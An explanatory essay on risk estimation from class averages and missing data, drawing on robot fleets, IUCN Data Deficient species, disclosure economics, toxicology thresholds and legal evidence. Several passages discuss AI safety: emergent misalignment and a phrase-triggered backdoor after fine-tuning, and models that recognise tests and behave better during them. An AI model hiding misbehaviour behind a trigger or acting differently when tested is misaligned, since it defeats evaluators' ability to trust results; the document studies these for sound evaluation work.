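An AI model's closest relative is usually the version its developer **fine-tuned** to make it. Fine-tuning is a relatively short period of extra training. The two versions are the same size and have nearly identical capabilities, so one would expect them to have similar risks.

Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) found an exception, which they called **emergent misalignment**. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, where its answers included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

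The flawed code alone was not enough to cause this. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model did not become misaligned. Betley and colleagues also trained a version to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. That version gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

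A model like this could pass the benchmark comparison in the EU code, because its capabilities have hardly changed. The comparison of tendencies is more likely to catch it. Under the code, "model" means a single version when a company compares two models, so a fine-tuned version does not automatically share the original's status. Because these results are published, a company that fine-tunes a model on similar data could also be expected to foresee the danger.

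Even a small chance of such a break can dominate the estimated risk. Suppose the original model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of a certain kind of question. Of the fine-tuned versions, 95% keep this rate, but in 5% it jumps to 20%. These shares are invented. The expected rate for a new version is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.1%,

or about 11 times the original's rate, although the typical version is no worse. This is a milder form of Littlewood and colleagues' argument, with 20% in place of their worst case of 100%.

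A short test of the new version would remove most of this doubt. A version with a 20% rate has about a 1% chance of answering all 20 questions harmlessly, compared with 98% for one with a 0.1% rate. After 20 harmless answers, the estimated rate falls from 1.1% to about 0.11%. The original's record justifies the low estimate only when combined with a direct test for the kind of change that would make the record irrelevant. The test would not help if the harmful behaviour depended on a phrase that none of the questions contained.

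### Average failure rates for kinds of AI component

If a component has no close relative with a useful record, an analyst might look for the average failure rate of its kind, as nuclear engineers do for pumps and valves. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which develops forecasting tools, has suggested such averages for AI components on two web pages, *Probability Priors* and *Trust Calibration*.

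| Type of component | Failure rate in *Probability Priors* | Failure rate in *Trust Calibration* |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | 0.01% | 1% |
| Machine learning model for one task | 2.4% | 5% |
| General language model | 9.1% | 10% |
| AI agent | 20% | 20% |

The two figures for ordinary code differ by a factor of 100, possibly because *Probability Priors* measures failures per call to the code, while *Trust Calibration* measures them per task. A task that makes 100 calls, each with a 0.01% chance of failure, has about a 1% chance of at least one failure. Neither page gives this explanation, and someone who used the wrong figure could misestimate the risk by a factor of 100.

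The first column covers only accidents. *Probability Priors* separately estimates the chance of deliberate misbehaviour at about 1% for language models and 14% for agents, which brings its total for agents to 34%. *Trust Calibration* does not separate accidents from deliberate misbehaviour. If its 20% includes both, the two pages also give different totals for agents.

Even where the pages agree on the average, they give it different weights. For a language model, the beta distribution in *Probability Priors* has the weight of 88 earlier uses, while the one in *Trust Calibration* has the weight of 10. The following estimates come from updating both distributions with the same records.

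| Component and record | Estimate from *Probability Priors* | Estimate from *Trust Calibration* |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, no record | 9.1% | 10% |
| Language model, 100 clean uses | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| Ordinary code, 1,000 clean uses | 0.009% | 0.09% |
| Ordinary code, 10,000 clean uses | 0.005% | 0.010% |

For the language model, two nearly identical averages give estimates that differ almost fivefold after 100 clean uses. For ordinary code, a tenfold difference remains after 1,000 clean uses. The weight should reflect how much failure rates vary within the class, but neither page has the records needed to calculate that variation.

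The pages also suggest adjustments that can produce impossible probabilities. *Probability Priors* multiplies the failure rate by up to 4 for difficult tasks and up to 5 for sensitive uses. A language model doing a very complex task in a safety-critical setting would then have a failure probability of 182%. The multiplier for sensitive uses probably mixes the likelihood of a failure with the harm it would do.

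*Trust Calibration* adjusts a component's risk by dividing its expected success rate by the success rate that its record supports. Suppose the expected success rate is 90% and the record supports 99.5%. The failure rate has fallen by 95%, from 10% to 0.5%, but the formula reduces the risk by only about 10%. If the record instead supports 70%, the failure rate has tripled, but the formula raises the risk by only 29%. The second error is more dangerous because it makes a bad component look much safer than it is. Multiplying the risk by the ratio of the new failure rate to the old one would correct both errors.

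*Probability Priors* describes most of its numbers as extrapolations instead of measurements, and calls one of them a placeholder until there is more research. An analyst can use these numbers to show how a calculation works, but shouldn't treat them as industry averages.

A more elaborate proposal comes from Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*. They define an AI system's risk as its expected harm over a period, and divide it into parts:

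risk ≈ risk from data + risk from hardware + risk from models and algorithms.

Ratings of the system's datasets, hardware and models provide the priors for the three parts. Once the system is in use, CENTRY predicts how the system will interact with its environment, compares the prediction with what happens, and revises the estimates when the two differ. CENTRY can then change which data, hardware or models the system uses.

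This design improves on a single average for all language models, because two systems that share a dataset but use different models would have the same prior for one part of the risk and different priors for another. But Banerjee and Raju say their division of the risk is a practical tool, and that a system's behaviour may not reveal which part caused a problem. They also leave out human oversight, external tools and other AI systems, although the method could be extended to include them.

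Analysts would have to check the ratings against actual failures before treating them as estimates of risk. For nuclear pumps, engineers count failures and running hours at each plant, which gives them both the average failure rate and how much it varies between plants. Public databases of AI incidents list some failures but not how many times people used each system without one, so an analyst can't calculate a failure rate from them.

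## When the data are missing for a reason

The delivery firm's average of 0.59% is the right estimate for a robot without records only if the lack of records is unrelated to the robot's reliability, but the two are often related. A depot that neglects its robots may also neglect its paperwork, and a fire in a robot may destroy its log. **Informative missingness** occurs when the chance of having no data depends on the risk itself, and the class average then needs a correction.

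### How far to move the estimate

Let m(θ) be the chance that a system with own rate θ has no data. Among the systems without data, each value of θ appears in proportion to its share of the class multiplied by m(θ). Their average risk is therefore

E[θ | no data] = E[θ m(θ)] / E[m(θ)].

Since Cov(θ, m) = E[θm] − E[θ]E[m], the same quantity is

E[θ | no data] = E[θ] + Cov(θ, m) / E[m].

This is the class average plus a correction. The correction is positive if riskier systems are more likely to lack data, negative if safer ones are, and zero if m is the same for every system.

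Suppose that 80% of the fleet's bad robots and 20% of its good ones have no records. In a fleet of 10,000, 800 bad robots and 1,800 good ones then lack records, so 31% of the robots without records are bad. Their average risk is 31% of 5% plus 69% of 0.1%, or about 1.6%. The formula gives the same answer. The covariance is 0.00265 and E[m] is 0.26, so the correction adds about 1.02 percentage points to the fleet average of 0.59%. A missing record is four times as probable for a bad robot as for a good one, so it is evidence that a robot is bad, though weaker evidence than a failure, which is 50 times as probable for a bad robot.

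| Bad robots without records | Good robots without records | Average risk of robots with records | Estimate for a robot without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.59% | 0.59% |
| 40% | 20% | 0.48% | 0.99% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.23% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 80% | 1.6% | 0.23% |

In practice the firm has to calculate its average from the robots that have records. In the third row it would get 0.23%, and applying this figure to the other robots would be wrong by a factor of seven. In the last row the robots without records have a lower risk than those with records, which could happen if engineers kept records only on robots that had started to make odd noises.

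Because m can't exceed 1, the corrected estimate for a system without data is at most the class average divided by the share of systems without data. For the fleet in the third row, this limit is 0.59% / 0.26, or about 2.3%.

### When an analyst can ignore the gaps

Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) gives two conditions under which an analyst doing Bayesian inference can ignore the process that made the data go missing. First, the data must be **missing at random**, which means that the chance of a gap may depend on what the analyst has observed but, given those observations, does not depend on the missing values themselves. Second, the parameters of the process that causes the gaps must be "distinct" from those she wants to estimate, so that she would learn nothing more about failure rates from knowing how often records go missing.

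Data can be "missing at random" even if some systems are more likely than others to have gaps, which makes the name confusing. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* uses "missing completely at random" when every system has the same chance of a gap. Suppose half the robots work from a northern depot, where 18% are bad and the clerks lose 80% of the records through pure carelessness. The rest work from a southern depot, where 2% are bad and the clerks lose 20%. Robots without records then have an average risk of 0.83%, well above the fleet's 0.59%. But if the firm knows a robot's depot, it can use that depot's average, 0.98% or 0.20%, and the missing record doesn't change the estimate. The firm would go wrong only if it pooled the surviving records, which come mostly from the south and have an average risk of 0.35%.

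The records that exist cannot show whether the gaps are ignorable. Suppose the firm has long records for 7,400 of its 10,000 robots, and 200 of these robots are clearly bad. At least two explanations fit the records perfectly:

1. The fleet has 1,000 bad robots. Bad robots lose their records 80% of the time and good ones 20% of the time.
2. The fleet has about 270 bad robots, and every robot had the same 26% chance of losing its record.

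The estimate for a robot without a record is 1.6% under the first explanation and 0.23% under the second. To choose between the explanations, the firm would have to recover some of the missing records, test some of the 2,600 robots without records, or find out how the records were lost, because more jobs by the 7,400 robots with records would not help.

### Species that nobody has studied enough

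Conservation biologists face this problem with thousands of species. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) publishes the Red List, which sorts species by extinction risk and counts those in the three worst categories for living species as "threatened". Cazalis, Santini and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritizing the reassessment of data deficient species on the IUCN Red List*, report that 20,469 species, or 14% of those assessed, are "Data Deficient", meaning that assessors knew too little about their populations or ranges to judge their risk.

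A summary table from IUCN (2016) gives three estimates of the threatened share of each group of animals. The lowest counts none of the Data Deficient species as threatened, and the highest counts all of them. The "best" estimate leaves them out, in effect assuming that they are threatened as often as the rest. For freshwater fishes, dragonflies, damselflies, crabs, crayfish and shrimps together, *One-quarter of freshwater fauna threatened with extinction* gives a range of 18% to 42%. Applying the "best" method to these figures gives about 24%.

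The convention may be too optimistic, because a species with a tiny range is both hard to find and easy to wipe out. *Ongoing declines for the world's amphibians in the face of emerging threats* therefore treats the average for amphibians, 40.7%, as a minimum for the 909 Data Deficient ones. On the other hand, the Red List's rules keep some threatened species out of the Data Deficient category. An assessor who is sure that a species is in trouble but unsure how much is supposed to pick another category, because "Data Deficient" is for species that might be anything from safe to critically endangered.

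Researchers have tried to replace the convention with predictions based on what they know about each species. Bland, Collen and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting the conservation status of data-deficient species*, trained seven kinds of machine-learning model on the life history, geography and exposure to threats of land mammals whose status was known. The models classified up to 92% of these species correctly. The best model predicted that 313 of 493 Data Deficient mammals, or 64%, were at risk, compared with 22% of assessed mammals. If the prediction is right, the odds of being Data Deficient are about six times as high for a threatened mammal as for a safe one.

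Borgelt, Dorber and colleagues (2022), in *More than half of data deficient species predicted to be threatened by extinction*, covered many more kinds of animal and some plants. They built a model using 28,363 species of known status and more than 400 possible predictors, including a species' taxonomic class, the size of its range, and the climate, land use and pollution within it. The model was right for 85% of the species in the quarter they had set aside for testing. They then applied it to 7,699 Data Deficient species and predicted that 56% were threatened, twice the 28% among the assessed species. Among Data Deficient amphibians, they predicted that 85% were threatened.

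By the time a later edition of the Red List appeared, assessors had classified 123 of these species, which allowed an independent test of the model. It had classified 94 of them correctly, or 76%. Its errors nearly cancelled, so it had predicted that 63 of the 123 would be threatened, and 62 were. Applying the average rate of 28% would have given only about 34.

This is good evidence against the convention, but the 123 species were not a random sample. Assessors can reclassify a species only when they know enough about it, and they tend to work through one group of animals at a time. The species still listed as Data Deficient may be safer or more threatened than those 123.

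Estimates for reptiles also vary a great deal.

| Study | Data Deficient reptiles predicted to be threatened | Assessed reptiles that are threatened |
|---|---|---|
| *Overcoming data deficiency in reptiles* | 19% | 19% |
| *Automated assessment reveals that the extinction risk of reptiles is widely underestimated* | 29% | 21% |
| Borgelt and colleagues | 59% | 19% |

The study in the first row, which supports the convention, covered only 292 Data Deficient species. Its model classified every species correctly in cross-validation, but only 79% of 29 species that assessors had recently re-examined. Borgelt and colleagues point out that they included over 1,000 Data Deficient reptiles, some of them marine, and that marine reptiles are probably more threatened. But Cazalis and colleagues count only 20 Data Deficient reptiles that live entirely at sea, so these can't explain much of the difference.

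All these models assume that a Data Deficient species is as likely to be threatened as an assessed species with the same measured traits. In Rubin's terms, they treat the data as missing at random given the traits. This assumption is weaker than the convention's, but it could still be false. For example, two frog species may have similar ranges and habitats, but nobody may have seen one of them since 1970 because it is dying out.

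The convention sometimes works well. *Tracking the rising extinction risk of sharks and rays* found that in the Northeast Atlantic and the Mediterranean, the Data Deficient species resemble the assessed ones in size and depth, and that including predictions for them hardly changed the overall trend. The study warns that the same may not hold in seas that biologists know less well.

Many gaps have ordinary causes, such as lack of money, a remote habitat, a recent discovery or an overcautious assessor. Only 0.4% of birds are Data Deficient, because birds are popular and their assessors made a systematic effort to use indirect evidence. Cazalis and colleagues used factors such as the number of scientific articles about a species, the roads in its range, and the wealth and armed conflicts of the countries where it lives to predict whether it has enough data. These causes may still be correlated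 with extinction risk. For example, a range without roads is harder to study but may also be safer for the species.

### Silence as bad news

A company can choose which of its test results to publish. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued, in separate papers, that buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news, and that sellers will then reveal almost everything.

Suppose five suppliers sell machines that fail on 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of jobs, respectively. Each supplier knows its own rate and can prove it at no cost. Buyers know the five rates but not which supplier has which, and they pay more for a machine they think is safer.

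1. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average, 3%. The suppliers with rates of 1% and 2% lose by this, so they publish.
2. Buyers now know that a silent supplier has a rate of 3%, 4% or 5%, so they assume 4%. The supplier with a rate of 3% publishes.
3. The average of the two that remain is 4.5%, so the supplier with a rate of 4% publishes too.
4. Only the worst supplier is still silent, and buyers correctly assume that its machines fail 5% of the time.

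Economists call this process **unravelling**. It happens only if the sellers have the data and buyers know they do. Publishing must also be cheap, lying must be impossible or too risky, and buyers must draw the right conclusion when a seller publishes nothing. The following table shows what happens to the five suppliers when one of these conditions fails.

| Situation | Suppliers that publish | Rate that buyers assume for a silent supplier |
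|---|---|---|
| All the conditions hold | 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% | 5% |
| Publishing costs a supplier as much as looking 1.2 points worse | 1%, 2% | 4% |
| Each supplier has a 50% chance of having no test results | 1%, 2%, 3%, if they have results | 3.4% |
| Buyers assume the class average whenever a supplier is silent | 1%, 2% | 3%, although the true average is 4% |

In the third row, buyers can't tell a supplier that has no results from one that is hiding bad ones. As a result, the innocent suppliers lose a little and the worst ones gain a lot. In the last row, buyers mistakenly use the class average for a supplier that chose to be silent, which makes silence profitable.

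People do make this mistake. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which a sender had private information and could reveal it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts, but many receivers were not suspicious enough when information was withheld. Senders expected this, and their beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, so the more lenient they thought receivers would be, the more they could gain by withholding information.

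The receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback. A hospital that buys one scanner in ten years doesn't get the feedback that a shopper gets from buying the same brand of batteries every month. An article on the economics site VoxEU concludes that governments should help customers understand what silence means.

### Unpublished safety results for AI agents

Companies that sell AI agents publish little about how safe the agents are. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, searched public sources up to the end of 2025 for information about 30 widely used agents. They found no results from the company's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four agents had a safety report on the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Reports on the underlying language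 model are more common, but an agent's risk also depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

The unravelling argument applies best when a company clearly has results. For example, outsiders tested HubSpot's Breeze agents by trying to break in, but the company discloses neither the methods nor the results. Nine of the 30 agents have published capability scores, but Staufer and colleagues note that these agents often lack published safety results. A company that can afford to run and publish capability tests can't easily blame cost for the lack of safety tests, although good safety tests may cost more.

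In other cases, the data may be missing for harmless reasons. Most of the agents run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, so a small company may be relying on tests by the model's developer. A new product may not have been in use long enough to have a record. Some companies may share their results privately with customers. "None found" in the index means only that the researchers found nothing public. They asked the companies to check the entries, but only four sent substantive comments.

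The list of known problems doesn't settle the matter either. Security incidents or concerns had been reported for eight agents, including Manus, for which the researchers found only one of the eight kinds of safety information they looked for, and Claude Code, the only agent for which they found all eight. Security researchers may look harder at popular products, and neither the index nor the public databases of AI incidents gives the number of tasks each agent has done.

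When few companies publish results, the fact that a particular company hasn't is only weak evidence about that company. If 25 out of 30 agents have no published results, the limit on the correction means that their average risk is at most 30/25, or 1.2 times, the average for all 30. But nobody knows the average for all 30. An estimate based on the few agents with published results could be wrong by a much larger factor, as the delivery firm's estimate would be if it used 0.23% for the robots without records.

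### Tests that a system can recognise

Data can also be missing when a test result exists. If a system can detect a test and behaves better during it, the result does not show how the system behaves in use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution while the test was running. Regulators exposed the practice in 2015.

A language model could do something similar if test questions look different from real requests. The effect on the evidence would be the same whether the model planned to deceive anyone or training had made it more careful with such questions.

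The fine-tuned model from the discussion of emergent misalignment shows how large this effect can be. There was a 95% chance that it gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time and a 5% chance that it gave them 20% of the time, for an average of 1.1%. Suppose that a model with the 20% rate recognises some share of the test questions as tests and answers those harmlessly. The table gives the estimated risk in ordinary use after 20 harmless test answers.

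| Share of test questions that a bad version recognises | Chance that it passes all 20 | Estimated risk after it passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 12% | 0.23% |
| 90% | 67% | 0.79% |
| All | 100% | 1.1% |

In the last row, a bad version is as likely to pass the test as a good one, so a pass doesn't change the estimate. An evaluator who didn't know about the recognition would report 0.11%, a tenth of the correct figure.

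Whether a longer test would help depends on how the model recognises the test. If the model has an independent 90% chance of recognising each question as part of a test, a bad version would have less than a 2% chance of passing 200 questions. If it recognises something that all the questions share, such as their format or an artificial computer environment, a bad version could pass any number of them. The evaluator would then need questions that the model can't tell from real requests, or records of what it does in real use.

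## When to act on the average and when to require data on the case

Collecting data on a particular system takes time and money. Whether a decision-maker should collect them depends on what she would do without them and how likely they are to change that decision.

Suppose the delivery firm must decide which robots to send out for 1,000 jobs each. A failure costs $100, and each robot's work is worth $800 before subtracting the cost of failures. The table also shows the result if the work is worth $500.

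| Robot | Expected failures | Expected cost of failures | Gain if the work is worth $800 | Gain if the work is worth $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | $100 | $700 | $400 |
| Bad | 50 | $5,000 | −$4,200 | −$4,500 |
| Blind pick | 5.9 | $590 | $210 | −$90 |

At $800, a firm that knows only the average should use every robot, for an expected gain of $210 each. If it knew which robots were bad, it would use only the good ones and gain 90% of $700, or $630 per robot in the fleet. The difference of $420 is the **value of perfect information**, the most that the firm should pay per robot for a test that is always right. In general,

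value of perfect information = E[max(0, V − C)] − max(0, V − E[C]),

where V is the value of the work and C is the expected cost of failures for a robot of known type.

At $500, the average leads to the opposite decision. The firm should use no robots, although 90% of them are worth using. A perfect test would then be worth 90% of $400, or $360.

The test is worth the most, $441, when the work is worth $590, because a firm relying on the average would then have no reason to prefer either choice. The test is worth nothing if the work is worth more than $5,000, because even a bad robot would pay for itself, or if the work is worth less than $100, because no robot would. It is also worth nothing in a fleet where every robot fails on 0.59% of its jobs. Data on the case are therefore valuable when some members of the class fall on the other side of the break-even point from the average.

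Real tests make mistakes. The next table gives the value of trial runs with dummy parcels, where failures cost nothing.

| Trial jobs per robot | Value if the work is worth $800 | Value if the work is worth $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | $0 |
| 10 | $162 | $87 |
| 100 | $402 | $342 |
| Perfect information | $420 | $360 |

A single trial job is worthless in the last column because even a success lowers the expected cost of failures only from $590 to $568, and the firm would leave the robot in the warehouse either way. With 100 trial jobs, the firm should accept any robot that fails at most once, and it does almost as well as with a perfect test. Even if failures in the trial cost the usual $100, they would add only $59 per robot.

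### When the whole fleet shares one doubt

The firm has 10,000 robots, so at $800 it expects to gain $2.1 million by using them all untested. If each robot independently has a 10% chance of being bad, the total will usually fall within about $150,000 of this figure, because the share of bad robots will usually be close to 10%.

Now suppose all the robots share one new design, which has a 10% chance of being bad. Each robot's risk is still 0.59% per job, and the expected gain is still $2.1 million. But the firm has a 90% chance of gaining about $7 million and a 10% chance of losing about $42 million. A firm with $20 million in the bank would have a 10% chance of going bankrupt. Buying more robots of the same design would increase the possible loss.

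Uncertainty that all the robots share also takes far fewer trials to resolve. In the mixed fleet, a 100-job trial of one robot helps the firm decide only about that robot. With a shared design, the same trial informs the decision about all 10,000 robots, so it is worth about $4 million. The firm should therefore see the results of the first 100 jobs before it starts ten million.

Copies of an AI model are closer to the second fleet because they all run on the same weights (the numbers set during training) and so share the same flaws. Their individual mistakes can still differ, since users ask different things and the models generate their words partly at random, but uncertainty about the model's failure rate doesn't average out over a million users.

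### One agent or all of its type

A user and a designer can face quite different choices about the same machine. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma asks whose perspective should frame the decisions of self-driving cars, medical robots and similar machines. A user is concerned with a single choice that she would once have made herself, while a designer or regulator settles thousands of such choices at once.

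In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre has one team and two accidents. At the first accident, the team is certain to save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma considers this neither irrational nor immoral. But the certain rescue looks far too cautious to a designer who must settle 100 such choices in the same way. It would save 100 people in total, while the riskier option would save 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

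In another example, a self-driving car approaches a stumbling pedestrian. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A driver might stay in the lane to rule out two deaths. Over 100,000 such cases, however, staying would kill about 300 people, while changing lanes would kill about 200 and have only a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250. Thoma concludes that machines acting for individual users should sometimes be cautious about risk, while machines acting for designers or regulators should minimise expected harm.

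The second conclusion assumes, as she states, that the cases are independent. Suppose the 50% chance in the rescue example comes from doubt about whether a new rescue technique works at all. A designer who adopts it for 100 accidents then has a 50% chance of saving 300 people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Using the technique many times does not reduce the risk of saving nobody, so the designer has as much reason for caution as a person choosing once.

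Thoma finds problems with both ways of framing the choice. Designing for the individual user respects reasonable differences in how much risk people accept, and a company could even let users choose a setting. But if many users choose caution, more people will almost certainly die. Designing for the aggregate avoids those deaths but gives companies and governments control over decisions that individuals used to make. It can also be unfair to blame a user for a choice that makes sense only across a whole fleet, or to blame a designer for the total harm from settings that users wanted.

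### Letting an AI judge the individual case

The firm could trust its data, but a hospital that asks an AI which patients to treat may not know whether the AI shares its goals. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) compares acting on a group's average with delegating the individual decisions to an AI that may be either fully aligned with the hospital or fully opposed to it.

In the model, the payoff is 1 for treating a patient who benefits, −1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for treating nobody. The hospital knows the share p of each group who would benefit. Without the AI, it should treat everyone in the group if p is above one half and nobody otherwise. With the AI, it treats a share p of the group and lets the AI choose which patients. In the best case, the AI chooses exactly the patients who benefit, and the payoff is p. In the worst case, it chooses as many patients who don't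 benefit as possible, and the payoff is −p if p is at most one half and 3p − 2 if p is larger.

Fudenberg and Liang give an example with three age groups. The payoffs below, per patient in the group, follow from their formulas.

| Age | Share who benefit | Without the AI | Best case with the AI | Worst case with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 52% | 0.04 | 0.52 | −0.44 |
| 40–75 | 70% | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
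| Over 75 | 10% | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

In every group, the possible gain from using the AI equals the possible loss. For the youngest patients, both are 0.48. A hospital should therefore use the AI for everyone if it gives more weight to the best case, and for nobody if it gives more weight to the worst case. Limiting how many patients the AI can pick already helps, because without a limit a hostile AI could treat every patient who would not benefit.

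The hospital can improve the balance of possible gain against possible loss by also limiting the data it provides. Suppose the AI gets only data that can never put a young patient's chance of benefit above 76%, and picks 68% of the group. The possible gain falls to 0.32, but the possible loss falls further, to 0.16. For patients over 75, a similar limit keeps anyone's chance of benefit from being put below 5%. The possible gain is then 0.053, barely more than the possible loss of 0.047. As a hospital becomes more worried about the worst case, it should therefore stop using the AI first for the over-75s, then for the middle group, and last for the youngest. The youngest group is closest to the break-even point of one half, where information about individuals helps most because the average is least useful.

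In the model, the hospital knows how informative its data could be, but not how they relate to the benefit of treatment. The model also covers only one round of decisions. A real hospital could try the AI on a few patients and check the results, though an AI that behaved well during the trial might not continue to do so. Fudenberg and Liang leave learning from such trials, and AIs that are only partly misaligned, to future work.

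### Starting from the worst members of a class

Food regulators deal with far more chemicals than anyone can test, many present only in traces. Read-across can help when similar chemicals have good data. A second method sets a limit, the **threshold of toxicological concern**, so low that nearly any chemical of a given kind would be harmless below it. *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019) explains how Munro and his colleagues derived the main thresholds in 1996.

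1. They collected animal studies of 613 chemicals. For each chemical they took the highest dose at which a study had found no harm, using the most sensitive species, sex and type of harm.
2. They sorted the chemicals into three classes by chemical structure, using a set of 33 questions from 1978.
3. In each class they found the 5th percentile of these doses, so that about 95% of the chemicals had a higher one.
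4. They divided it by 100, the usual safety factor for applying animal results to people.

| Class | Chemicals | 5th percentile, mg per kg of body weight per day | Threshold, µg per kg per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: simple structures that the body breaks down easily | 137 | 3 | 30 |
| II: intermediate | 28 | 0.9 | 9 |
| III: structures that suggest toxicity or give no reason to presume safety | 448 | 0.15 | 1.5 |

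For an adult weighing 60 kg, the Class III threshold is 90 micrograms a day. If people who eat a lot of the food take in less of the chemical than this, the assessor can conclude, without testing the chemical, that harm is unlikely. If they take in more, she needs another method, such as an assessment based on data about the chemical. More and colleagues also forbid the use of thresholds where enough data already exist for a proper assessment, or where EU law requires companies to submit toxicity data, as it does for pesticides and food additives.

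A percentile is usually more cautious than an average, but unlike the average, it ignores how bad the members beyond it are. Suppose the delivery firm judged every robot by the 95th percentile of failure rates. With 10% of the robots bad, this is 5%, so at $800 the firm would use none of them and give up an expected gain of $210 per robot. If only 4% were bad, the 95th percentile would be 0.1%, and the firm would treat every robot as good, although the average failure rate would be 0.30%, three times as high.

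For chemicals, the rules deal with this partly by removing the worst groups in advance. Organophosphates, which include many insecticides, have a separate threshold of 0.3 micrograms per kg, because the 5th percentile for this group was about a tenth of that for other substances that harm the nerves. Chemicals that may damage DNA have a threshold of 0.0025 micrograms per kg. The method excludes some very potent carcinogens, along with steroids and substances that build up in the body. It also excludes metals, proteins, nanomaterials and other substances that Munro's records don't represent.

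Small classes are a problem here too, because Class II has only 28 chemicals and its 5th percentile depends on the one or two most toxic. In 2012 the European Food Safety Authority advised assessors to treat Class II chemicals as if they were in Class III, but it later returned to the separate threshold. The distribution for the large Class III has been more stable. *Threshold of Toxicological Concern*, an update for chemicals that cause cancer without damaging DNA, found that 90 such chemicals in this class had a distribution similar to Munro's.

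Drug regulators use the same idea for impurities that may damage DNA. Under FDA's *M7(R2) Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023), the American edition of an international guideline, the usual limit for an unstudied impurity is 1.5 micrograms a day, which corresponds to a theoretical lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000. The limit for food is 0.15 micrograms a day. The guideline calls the 1 in 100,000 figure "highly hypothetical" and says the actual increase in cancer is likely to be much smaller. The threshold is therefore useful for deciding which chemicals to leave untested, but not for estimating anyone's risk.

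The drug rules also let a company choose whether to collect data. If a computer model flags an impurity's structure, the company can either test the impurity on bacteria or keep it below the threshold, according to questions and answers published by the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The test result takes precedence over the prediction. A company that can easily remove the impurity may never test it, while one that would have to redesign its process has good reason to. Makers of harmless chemicals bear most of the burden of caution, but they can often avoid it by supplying data.

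*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similarly cautious rule for blocking dangerous actions by an AI. The rule uses the highest risk given by any hypothesis that is still plausible, rather than the average over all the hypotheses that remain possible. For a robot design with a 10% chance of being bad, suppose the firm treats a hypothesis as plausible as long as its posterior probability is at least 0.5%. After 61 clean jobs, the firm would still put the risk at 5%, although the posterior average has fallen to 0.13%. After one more clean job, it could drop the hypothesis that the design is bad and use 0.1%. With this cut-off, the chance that the firm ever underestimates the risk of a bad design is at most about 5%.

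Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation where an agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 rounds, and an unexpectedly high reward caused a fatal explosion. The most cautious versions blocked nearly every action, so the agent rarely died but earned very little. Moderate versions did about as well as a rule based on the posterior average. That rule also prevented all deaths when it blocked every action with even a small estimated risk. In this simulation, at least, the designer could get the same protection by using the plain posterior average and accepting less risk.

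### Can a class rate justify a verdict?

Relying on the average can lead a court to punish an innocent person, which is a worse mistake than a firm losing some money by leaving a good robot in the warehouse. Appeals judges twice threw out Charles Shonubi's sentence, refusing to measure his crime by what other smugglers had carried. Philosophers have tried to explain what, if anything, is wrong with this kind of evidence.

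*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) begins with a standard example. A bus causes harm, and a witness who is right about 70% of the time identifies it as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. In a second version there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. The chance of wrongly blaming the company is 30% in both versions. Yet courts readily accept the witness's testimony and would usually refuse to find the company liable on market share alone.

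Thomson (1986) discusses a similar case in which Red Cab operates 60% of the taxis in a town, so the probability that one of its cabs caused an accident is 0.6. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, she argues that a court that ruled against Red Cab on this basis would be right only by luck. The philosopher Ross describes her as claiming that bare statistics lack the right causal connection to the truth. If the witness is right, she says "Blue Bus" because a Blue Bus vehicle was there, but the company's market share would be the same whoever caused the accident.

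Enoch and colleagues express this with a condition from the theory of knowledge. A belief is **sensitive** if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Suppose someone holds a lottery ticket with a one in a million chance of winning. She can be almost certain that it has lost, but most people would say that she doesn't know it until she sees the result. If she reads the winning numbers in a newspaper, she does know, even if misprints leave the same one in a million chance that she has won. Her belief is then sensitive, because the newspaper would probably have printed her number if she had won. Her belief before she read the newspaper was not sensitive, because she would have held it even if she had won.

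An obvious reply is that the witness's evidence is statistical too, because her identification belongs to a class of identifications of which 70% are correct. A court that cares only about the number of wrong verdicts has no reason to prefer her testimony to the market share. Scholars also disagree about the exact condition that evidence should meet. Michael Pardo, a legal scholar, argues that courts should care about "safety" instead of sensitivity, where safety is roughly whether the belief could easily have been false. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against him and question the value of safety.

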